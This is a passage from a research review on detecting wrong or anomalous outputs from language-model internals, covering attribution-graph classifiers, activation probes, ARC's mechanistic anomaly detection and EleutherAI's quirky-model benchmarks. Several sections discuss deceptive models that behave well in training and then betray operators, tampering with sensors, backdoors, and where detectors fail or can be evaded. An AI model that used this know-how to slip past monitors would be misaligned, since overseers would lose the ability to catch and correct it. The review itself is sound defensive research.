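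The method first replaces each feed-forward part of the model with a *transcoder*, a network trained to produce the same output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, the method traces which tokens and features influenced the output and records this as an *attribution graph*. It then summarises the part of the graph that accounts for about 80% of the influence as a list of statistics, and trains a classifier on these statistics using steps labelled correct or incorrect.

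| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline | Chain-of-Embedding (better variant) | Trained probes on activations (better of two) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.532 | 0.536 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.694 | 0.544 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.536 | 0.560 |

Labels alone don't explain the graph classifier's lead, because the probes also learned from labels and did little better than guessing. However, these probes may be an unusually weak baseline. Huang and colleagues' probes scored above 0.80 on all five unshifted tasks, although they learned from equal numbers of right and wrong examples, while only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false task here were wrong.

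The graph classifier is also hard to use because these errors are so rare. A threshold that caught 95% of the wrong true-or-false steps would also flag 79% of the correct ones, raising more than 400 false alarms for every error caught. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical verification and present it as a way to study errors.

In arithmetic, the AUROC fell most, from 0.925 to 0.883, without the statistics on how active the features were and how strongly they influenced the output. Leaving out statistics about the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes were connected, lowered it only to 0.909. A third group includes the probability and entropy of the model's output, so the classifier partly relies on ordinary measures of confidence. Without that group, the classifier still scored 0.896, well above every baseline.

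When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, and some correct steps lay in a region with no incorrect steps. This is a problem for anomaly detection, because a detector that flagged steps far from the average would tend to flag unusual correct steps and miss the incorrect ones. Errors might still stand out in the full set of statistics, which has many more dimensions, but the classifier needed labels to find the boundary.

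That boundary also depends on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, even though GSM8K problems also involve arithmetic. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.551 on arithmetic and 0.458 on true-or-false expressions. A classifier trained on all three scored 0.652, 0.905 and 0.706, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has labelled examples of each.

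Those labels are expensive and imperfect. For GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues had a larger model judge each step. On about 700 steps from the other two tasks, that model's judgments matched the human consensus 84% of the time. For those two tasks, they also checked each step with a program and kept only the labels on which both methods agreed.

The graphs also helped repair errors. When asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and Zhao and colleagues used the graph to trace it to a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that specific features caused the errors, but not how often such repairs would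 work.

### A score tested only on a toy circuit

Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, proposes a score for cases in which someone has already found the circuit for a task:

$$\text{EICS} = \frac{\widetilde{\Delta \text{EI}}}{1+C}.$$

The numerator estimates how much more information the whole circuit transmits than its parts do separately. $C$ measures disagreement along the circuit's connections. For each connection, a linear approximation predicts the receiving unit's activation from the sending unit's, and $C$ grows with the prediction error.

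The only evidence is a simulation of a six-node circuit, in which the score fell as Krasnovsky added noise and made the two branches less alike. This result was almost guaranteed, because the score penalises exactly these changes. Krasnovsky leaves tests on language models to later work.

The definition of $C$ also has a weakness that the simulated circuit shares. If a unit adds an input of 2 to an input of 3, its activation is 5, which neither input predicts alone, so $C$ is above zero even though the circuit is working perfectly. A high value could therefore mean only that a circuit combines many inputs.

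### Does the inside add anything to the output?

An internal score can rank answers well and still be useless to someone who already has the output. Miao and colleagues derive a condition for when combining two scores helps. They assume that both scores follow bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the gaps between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, with $\delta_1$ the larger. Adding some of the weaker score improves the AUROC only if

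$$\rho < \frac{\delta_2}{\delta_1},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores among answers of the same correctness. Circe's two internal signals together have an AUROC of 0.689 and likelihood has 0.595, so the ratio is about 0.49. Likelihood helps if its correlation with the internal score is below that.

Adding both internal signals to likelihood raises the AUROC by 0.12, but likelihood is only one of many things an operator can observe. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a much stronger baseline that included the answer, its length and format, its full text, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the question itself. They trained a classifier on each kind of information and another to combine their scores. Then they added the score of a probe on the model's activations and kept everything else the same.

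The experiments tested two models on cybersecurity questions. One task was multiple choice, and the other was open-ended and required the model to recall the identifier of an attack technique or a software weakness.

| Model and task | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
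| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Activations predicted errors better in the open-ended task than in multiple choice, yet added far less to the baseline there. Much of this is due to how Li and colleagues defined an error. They counted an answer as wrong only if it gave an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct. Knowing only which identifier Qwen gave was enough to predict these errors with an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. But in all four rows, adding activations closes between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

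The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. When the multiple-choice baseline included only the text of the option that Llama chose, activations seemed to add 0.060. Adding Llama's full response to the baseline reduced this to 0.039, while the result for the baseline and activations combined hardly changed. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore available from the response text. Studies that compare an internal score only with token probabilities probably also overstate what the score adds.

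However, Li and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same source, which favours text classifiers. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) compared text classifiers with a detector that combines activations, token probabilities and attention. They trained on three sets of questions that require combining several facts, then tested on questions from those sets and from three simpler sets. The text classifiers came within a few percentage points of the detector on familiar data but did much worse on the hardest unfamiliar sets. Internal signals may therefore add more when the test questions differ from the training questions, as Huang and colleagues found when they compared counterfactual simulation with confidence.

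Comparing several answers from the model can work better than examining its internal computation. When Qwen3.5-9B answered TriviaQA questions from memory, a method that compares ten extra answers reached an AUROC of 0.921, against 0.874 for the internal detector of Liu and colleagues. When the prompt included a relevant passage, the internal detector did better, at 0.930 against 0.840. All of these internal detectors were trained on labelled answers, so the results don't show how much a score such as Circe would add to an equally strong baseline.

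### Recognising hard questions

A score can also predict errors by recognising hard questions. In one test of Circe, Miao and colleagues mixed GSM8K problems with TheoremQA, a harder benchmark, and Circe scored 0.832 on Llama-3-8B. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.793 on the same mixture, although this method had averaged 0.442 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.500 on the reasoning ones. It probably did better on the mixture because it distinguished the easier benchmark from the harder one.

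*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this explanation on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe used the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

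Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including the length of the proof and the number of rules. The baseline now scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, an increase of 0.053 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Simple facts about a question were thus about as useful as its activations, and the test could not establish that the activations added anything. (One of the six facts was which option is correct, which no operator would know.)

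Comparing answers to the same question holds question difficulty constant. Kirin compared 73 pairs of sampled answers, each with one right and one wrong, and the probe gave the right answer a higher score in 74% of them. So the score reflects more than difficulty, at least for this task. On GSM8K the figure was 53%, and the uncertainty interval included chance.

Within a question, the probe may be detecting how early the model settles on an answer. In most pairs, the model settled on the wrong answer sooner than the right one. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. On the 73 pairs, a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, ranking 75% correctly, so this information was also present in the text.

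The same test would be useful for Circe, whose published AUROCs compare answers to different questions. A score that only reflects how hard a question is can still help a model abstain on hard questions. But it cannot be used to choose between several answers to the same question, and an operator might get the same benefit by estimating difficulty from the question alone.

### What the gains are worth when a model can abstain

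Neither Miao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report selective risk, but we can estimate it by assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong and that it gives only the 70% with the best scores.

| Change | AUROC | Estimated selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding consistency to Circe's other two signals | 0.697 to 0.718 | 13.8% to 13.1% |
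| Adding activations to the output baseline, Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 to 0.808 | 11.2% to 9.6% |
| Adding activations to the output baseline, Llama, open-ended | 0.971 to 0.975 | 1.6% to 1.3% |

Most of the reduction from 20% comes from signals that were already there before the addition. The value of the remaining reduction depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the operator can read the model's activations.

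Kirin measured selective risk, the error rate among the answers that are not withheld. At 70% coverage, ranking answers by their length and token probabilities gave an error rate of 11.6%, and adding activations reduced it to 7.4%. On 614 test answers, this means about 32 errors instead of 50 among the 430 answers given. The probe's input was everything up to the line with the final answer, and the model had often stated its conclusion by then, so the probe was often checking a finished answer rather than forecasting one.

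The early probe, which reads only the first 48 tokens, did not measurably improve abstention once four complete answers to each question were available. Kirin added the probe to a baseline that included how many of the other answers agreed, along with their length, token probabilities and the question's features. This changed selective risk, averaged over all coverage levels, by less than 0.001.

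An early score could still save computation by showing which answers are worth finishing. Kirin started six answers to each of 180 harder questions, used a probe after 80 tokens to choose two to complete, and returned the one that scored higher. This method was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 40.6% when three answers were completed and the same probe chose among them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 12.2 percentage points, and choosing early would have needed slightly more tokens.

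## The proposal of mechanistic anomaly detection

In November 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a way to detect outputs that look right but were produced for a bad reason. A score that predicts wrong answers does not help with these outputs. His post, written for ARC, describes joint work with Mark Xu.

In his example of the diamond in the vault, the owner could use the model's predictions to search many security plans for one where the cameras show an undisturbed diamond. If tampering with the cameras is easier than guarding the diamond, a search through enough plans will probably find one that lets a thief take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place.

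### Why labels cannot separate the two cases

If the owner labels past cases "safe" or "stolen" by watching the footage, they will label successful tampering "safe", and a classifier trained on these labels will learn to approve it. The owner could instead keep only cases in which a guard stood next to the diamond and confirmed that it was real. Every label would then be right, but the rules "safe if the diamond is there" and "safe if the cameras show the diamond" would fit the labels equally well.

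The parentheses models had the same ambiguity, but researchers could resolve it by writing new strings for which the two rules give different answers. The vault's owner can't create such test cases for tampering that nobody would notice.

Christiano hopes to find the difference inside the model. To predict the footage of a fake diamond correctly, the model probably has to represent the fake somewhere.

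### The procedure

1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, $\pi$, of why the model so often predicts an undisturbed diamond in these cases.
3. When the model predicts an undisturbed diamond for a new plan, test whether $\pi$ also accounts for this prediction.
4. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

For example, $\pi$ might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same between frames. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but $\pi$ no longer explains why. ARC argues that $\pi$ would fail to explain this even if the fake matched the diamond atom by atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a large disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement.

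A large model will have many reasons for predicting an undisturbed diamond, and tampering may be one of them. Even if nobody tampered in the trusted cases, the model may have given tampering a small probability. Christiano therefore looks for the least favourable explanation that still fits the trusted set. In a simplified version, reason $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the trusted predictions and a share $r_k(x)$ of the new one, and people believe that bad reasons account for at most $\varepsilon$ of the trusted predictions. The score is

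$$s(x) = \min_{S}\ \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x) \quad\text{over all sets } S \text{ with}\quad \sum_{k\in S} p_k \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

A low score means that nearly everything in the trusted set can be explained without the reasons behind the new prediction.

| Reason the diamond appears | Share of trusted predictions | Score if it causes the new prediction, $\varepsilon$ = 1% | Score if it causes the new prediction, $\varepsilon$ = 10% |
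| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

Tampering is the only reason that can be left out when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, but raising $\varepsilon$ to 10% allows the lock to be left out too, so the detector flags a legitimate defence.

Christiano adds that an explanation may leave out whole mechanisms but must not leave out individually chosen cases. Otherwise, it could leave out any single new case and still explain almost as much, so the detector would flag everything.

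Building and using this score requires no examples of tampering. However, people must vouch for the trusted set and estimate $\varepsilon$, and both are hard if they can't recognise tampering.

### What counts as an explanation

Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of why the model predicts an undisturbed diamond, one that derives the predictions from the model's weights and the kinds of input it receives. The explanation that training rewarded accurate predictions is true, but it applies equally to the footage of a fake.

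People don't have to understand this explanation. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) presents this as the method's main advantage over interpretability research, which tries to make a model's workings understandable. A program could find the part of the network that accounts for the trusted predictions without anyone knowing what that part computes. It would then flag an input if some other part had an important effect on the output.

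*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes *heuristic arguments* as an alternative to mathematical proof, which would be too strict a standard for a large network. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate that further arguments can change. By default, it treats quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are connected.

Mathematicians use such arguments for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were independent, both would be prime in about one case in 191. But if $n$ is an odd prime, $n+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes brings the estimate to about one in 145. This explains why twin primes are about as common as they are, though it doesn't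 prove that there are infinitely many.

The same reasoning could apply to the vault. Suppose that in 90% of trusted cases the model predicts that camera 1 will show the diamond, and that it predicts the same for camera 2 equally often. If the two predictions were independent, the model would make both in 81% of cases. If it actually makes both in 90%, an argument has to account for the other nine percentage points, perhaps through activations that represent the diamond's position and influence both predictions. When a thief tampers with both cameras, the predictions still agree, but those activations no longer explain the agreement.

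Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any general method can accept the valid arguments of this kind without accepting spurious ones. ARC also considered *causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, as another way to define an explanation. Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

ARC's method differs from measuring the distance between activations. If the power fails and a guard lights the vault with a torch, many activations may be far from their usual values, although the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. A distance score might flag this case and miss a careful swap that changes only a few activations. ARC's method is meant to flag the swap and ignore the change in lighting. But nobody has an algorithm that finds the explanation it requires, so practical detectors use substitutes,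 such as the Mahalanobis distance or Keenan and colleagues' measure of how well trusted examples account for an output.

### Telling two mechanisms apart

The procedure fails if two mechanisms differ but no efficient test can distinguish them. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for such a case in number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by choosing a random $a$ below $n$ and testing whether

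$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n .$$

Every prime passes, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every $a$ because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for the much simpler reason that its only prime factor is itself.

Someone using this test to search for a prime with some further property might find only Carmichael numbers if few primes had that property. Similarly, a search for plans that keep the diamond on camera might mostly find plans that involve tampering.

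A better test can separate primes from composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, such as 561. Dividing $2^{280}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. But Christiano sees no obvious way to derive the better test automatically from the Fermat test, and mathematicians didn't have it until the 1970s.

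Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms lacked an efficient test to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the principle is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the principle is false, other approaches have the same problem, because even perfect labels couldn't train a detector that no efficient computation can implement.

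### Harmless novelty

A detector that distinguishes mechanisms well may also flag good outcomes that come about in a new way. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a robbery is as new as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on ARC's post, considered this the typical case, because people want AI to do things nobody has done before. A new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if no earlier drug has worked. Christiano replied that the patient may become healthy for a new reason, but should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal one, which is that the patient is healthy.

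To make this distinction, he suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. For the new input, the detector would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately, but for as little of the agreement between them as possible. The explanation would still have to account for nearly all the agreement in the trusted set.

If a new defence stops the thief, any explanation of the two readings has to include the fact that the diamond is safe. That fact also explains why the readings agree, so the detector doesn't flag the case. If the thief tampers with both sensors, an explanation can cover each act of tampering without explaining why the two false readings match, so the detector flags the case.

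David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025, doubts that any such boundary will hold. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that protects the diamond with nanobots of its own. He finds it hard to believe that a detector would treat this as the usual reason and still flag tampering. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a different type of drill, whereas his former colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He also questions whether the disagreement is meaningful, since nobody knows what the algorithm would look like.

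ARC's later idea, as Matolcsi describes it, relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan, a thief may steal the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If it carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A detector could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted camera images still agree.

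Matolcsi thinks this could be useful but sees several problems. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, although he expects a more efficient search could deal with this. If the AI hires people to tamper, deleting actions may only prevent the hiring and leave the cameras in agreement. An honest AI may also have to defend the cameras against a robber who tampers with them. Deleting half its actions would then leave some cameras unprotected and make the pictures disagree, so the detector would flag the honest plan. ARC acknowledges this last weakness and, by Matolcsi's account, had no solution.

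### Reasons drawn too narrowly or too broadly

Christiano also hoped to catch a model that behaves well in training only so that it can betray its operators later. Matolcsi sees no clear way to define the "usual reason" in this case. A narrow definition will cause false alarms on unfamiliar inputs, while a broad one may miss the betrayal because the model could be acting for the same reason throughout, to gain power in the long run.

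Vikrant Varma had raised a similar objection under the original post, and Christiano's reply explains why the method searches over partial explanations. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth, and during training always decides to tell it. An explanation that replaces this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" will account for all the training behaviour but not for an output that the model produces after deciding to lie, so the detector will flag that output.

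This answers the objection if the model never lied in the trusted set. But Matolcsi points out that a deceptive model may have done small, unnoticed harm during training. An explanation that assumes the model always "tells the truth" would then fail to account for part of the trusted behaviour, and a later betrayal would not be entirely new.

The explanation may also rest on concepts that don't match human ones. Ramana Kumar suggested that what looks like the model's concept of a lasting object might be a group of circuits that matches that concept only on the training data. The explanation could then hold on a new input even if the diamond were gone. Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example. He added that an explanation covering both the trusted cases and the new input does no harm as long as another explanation covers only the trusted cases, because the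 detector uses whichever is least favourable.

### The cost of finding explanations

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano divides the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether they apply to a given output. He considers finding them the main technical risk. He hopes an explanation need not be larger than the model, so that a program could learn it alongside the model during training. For GPT-3, that would allow an explanation with up to 175 billion parameters.

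Christiano shows that this can't be true in general, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Specifying the rules takes perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity on the grid may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. The plan may still work for *gliders*, small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. They arise by chance during a simulation, so a search that uses about as much computation as the simulation should find them too. Christiano therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding *and running* the model. He had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

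Matolcsi is pessimistic even about an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model can solve the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then a case where the two would disagree, and the challenge is to detect it without running the slow model. He gives the example of a neural network that plays chess well and an exhaustive search through all possible games. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the search.

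ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Christiano has since said that ARC does expect to be able to explain a chess-playing network, though he thinks it will be about as hard as explaining a language model. No one has yet explained either kind of network, so the disagreement is about what future methods will be able to do.

### Benchmarks instead of a definition

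Researchers can test detectors without settling what a "reason" is. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) proposes building increasingly difficult tests and better methods for passing them. Each test mixes normal and anomalous inputs, and the detector is not told during training which are which.

Christiano had already suggested backdoors as a starting point. To make the test hard, the defender would commit to a detection method before an attacker chose how to install the backdoor. He also wanted tests with mechanisms that arise naturally. For example, a language model may write that a character screams because the character is scared or excited. A detector given only examples of scared characters should flag the excited ones.

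Jenner and colleagues add tests in which a model tampers with measurements, tests with attacks designed to evade a detector, and experiments on whether a model trained against a detector learns to behave well or only to avoid detection. They also want to vary one source of difficulty at a time, such as how much the new inputs differ from the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI later used their two-rule language models to test detectors under this kind of variation.

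A backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, whereas the deceptive models that worry these researchers might misbehave for the first time after deployment. This difference affects which methods are suitable. Further training on trusted data can make a model forget a backdoor, but it makes little sense against a deceptive model, because the trusted data are its ordinary training data.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an anomaly in their programme depends on intuitive judgment, and that their benchmarks may be poor substitutes for realistic cases. They suggest using many different benchmarks and making them artificially hard. This would make a good result more convincing, but it could not guarantee that a detector would catch a new kind of anomaly, a guarantee that ARC's theory was meant to provide.

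### ARC's work in 2026

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), now back as ARC's executive director, still plans to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, but he now wants to use them mainly to predict how a model will behave in new situations and to train it against those predictions. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%.

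Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer (2026) writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but he can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. The work is "mostly on the back burner".

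ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. For simple networks with random weights, it has methods that use less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, and it has launched a public contest to improve them. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. Winer adds that, in the worst case, someone could disguise a finished network so well that no efficient analysis of its weights would reveal how it works. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as it forms during training.

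If these estimates work, they could warn an operator without anyone having to define a normal reason. The operator could ask how likely an investigation of a particular action would be to uncover something terrible, and the estimate should rise sharply when a model begins to seize control. But it would not rise if the model hid its actions so well that investigators would find nothing. Christiano writes that ARC would still have to handle that case by defining the causes behind what people observe, as it tried to do with the vault.

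## Anomaly detectors on language models trained to follow two rules

Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used their two-rule language models to test many of the simpler statistics used in place of ARC's explanations.

### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced these "quirky" models, along with 12 datasets for training them. The original prompts used only two names. The models learned to answer accurately when the prompt named Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it named Bob.

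In one dataset, each question is whether a named person thinks that a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The table shows two such questions, with an invented fallible rule that gives the answer "yes" for every capital city.

| Question | Answer if the prompt names Alice | Answer if the prompt names Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does Paris have more than a million inhabitants? | yes | yes |
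| Does Canberra have more than a million inhabitants? | no | yes |

A detector should flag both answers in the last column. The answer about Canberra is wrong, and the one about Paris is right only because Paris is large as well as a capital, so the rule behind it will fail on other cities. Johnston and colleagues are thinking of training, where rewarding a model for a right answer that came from a bad rule may reinforce the rule. People training a model would therefore want to find such answers and investigate or discard them.

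Johnston and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. Five datasets contain arithmetic. The others include the populations and hemispheres of cities, science questions (SciQ), the sentiment of a text, and natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models often learned to answer correctly before they learned the fallible rule, and some began to overfit before learning it. Llama did not learn to switch rules on NLI, SciQ or hemispheres, and Mistral did not learn to switch on modular addition.

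### What a detector gets to see

When every normal prompt contains "Alice", a detector can succeed just by flagging prompts without that name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The language models were trained on all 32, but the detectors' trusted set contains only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and with twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector gives higher anomaly scores to the prompts with Bob-like names, even though the names and difficulty level in both groups are absent from the trusted set.

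Scoring activations this way requires no correct answers and no examples of the fallible rule, but someone must be able to confirm that the trusted prompts are trustworthy. This is easy here because the researchers assigned the names. They report AUROCs and do not set a threshold.

In the *online* setting, a detector learns only from the trusted set, as it must if an operator wants to catch bad behaviour the first time it happens. In the *offline* setting, it can also use the whole test set, without knowing which prompts are anomalous. This suits an operator who can collect outputs and investigate them later.

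The best offline detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies equally in every direction. If many test prompts have Bob-like names and form their own cluster, the test set then varies most along the line between the two clusters. The score gives extra weight to distance in that direction. The detector could work less well in practice if anomalies are rare or have different causes, because they might not form a cluster.

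### Plain activations against mechanistic features

The simplest detectors use the activations after each layer. Others use attribution patching to estimate, for each attention head, how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's activation were replaced with its average. A variant, *probe shift*, estimates how much the same replacement would change the output of a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

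Attribution could have an advantage if a model works out both answers on every prompt and chooses between them at the end, a possibility EleutherAI raised in its first progress report. In that case, the activations might look much the same for both groups of names, while the parts that influence the answer would differ.

A third set of features comes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One score is the number of features that are active on a new prompt but were never active on the trusted set.

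Most of the other detectors use either the Mahalanobis distance or the *local outlier factor*, which compares how far an input lies from its nearest trusted neighbours with how far those neighbours lie from their own neighbours. The table shows AUROCs averaged over datasets for all questions, for questions on which the two rules agree, and for questions on which they differ.

| Detector | Mistral, all | Mistral, agree | Mistral, differ | Llama, all | Llama, agree | Llama, differ |
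| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.730 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| Sparse autoencoder, new features | – | – | – | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.715 |
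| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The detectors did about as well when the rules agreed as when they differed. They were therefore not just spotting wrong answers.

Attribution has a tiny lead on Mistral, but the averages don't cover the same datasets. The attribution and probe shift averages include squaring, which is missing from the activation results. On the nine shared datasets, the local outlier factor averages 0.846 with activations, 0.837 with attribution and 0.838 with probe shift. EleutherAI's first report also gives a higher figure, 0.871, for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, which beat every online attribution method tested. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

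The results also vary between datasets, which the averages obscure. The AUROCs for the local outlier factor on each dataset are below. An asterisk marks a dataset on which the model did not learn to switch rules.

| Dataset | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
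| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999* | 0.885* | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583* | 0.537* |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558* | 0.553* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572* | 0.410* |

Detectors that use Llama's activations average an AUROC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 0.56 on everything else. Almost no individual case is therefore close to the overall AUROC of 0.762, and an operator would get either a very good detector or a nearly useless one, depending on the task.

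On Mistral, attribution features worked far better than activations for NLI, but worse than guessing for sentiment. On Llama, they worked better than activations for sentiment. Choosing the right features for each task would help a lot, but it requires labelled anomalies. Using both at once didn't help. On Mistral, a Mahalanobis detector that pooled the two kinds of features reached 0.850 and one that averaged their scores reached 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone.

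These attribution features may also have missed an important part of the mechanism. EleutherAI compared prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and traced which connections made the difference. On several datasets, a connection between the feed-forward parts of Mistral's last two layers seemed to play a large role in switching rules. Measuring attention heads could not have revealed this connection. The comparison can't serve as a detector because it requires prompts known to trigger the fallible rule, but attribution might do better with a wider choice of components.

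### How much of the signal is the name?

With only the names Alice and Bob, the average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had learned the fallible rule well. When Johnston and colleagues varied the names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition, and many of the drops were large.

EleutherAI saw a similar drop with the original detection method, which trains classifiers to predict the model's answers on easy questions and looks for unusual patterns in their predictions. A good classifier should not depend on names, so the drop suggests that names had been affecting the scores.

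Varying the names removes the simplest shortcut, but a model that switches rules still has to represent which group a name belongs to. A detector could respond to that representation rather than to the rule the model then applies. Modular addition happens to serve as a control, because Mistral did not learn to switch rules there. The detector on its activations still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999, so it must have found some difference that hardly affects the answers, most likely the names themselves. The near-perfect scores on other arithmetic datasets could have the same cause.

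Recognising a name could still help against a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a detector can tell one way of reasoning from another.

### Different detectors, same datasets

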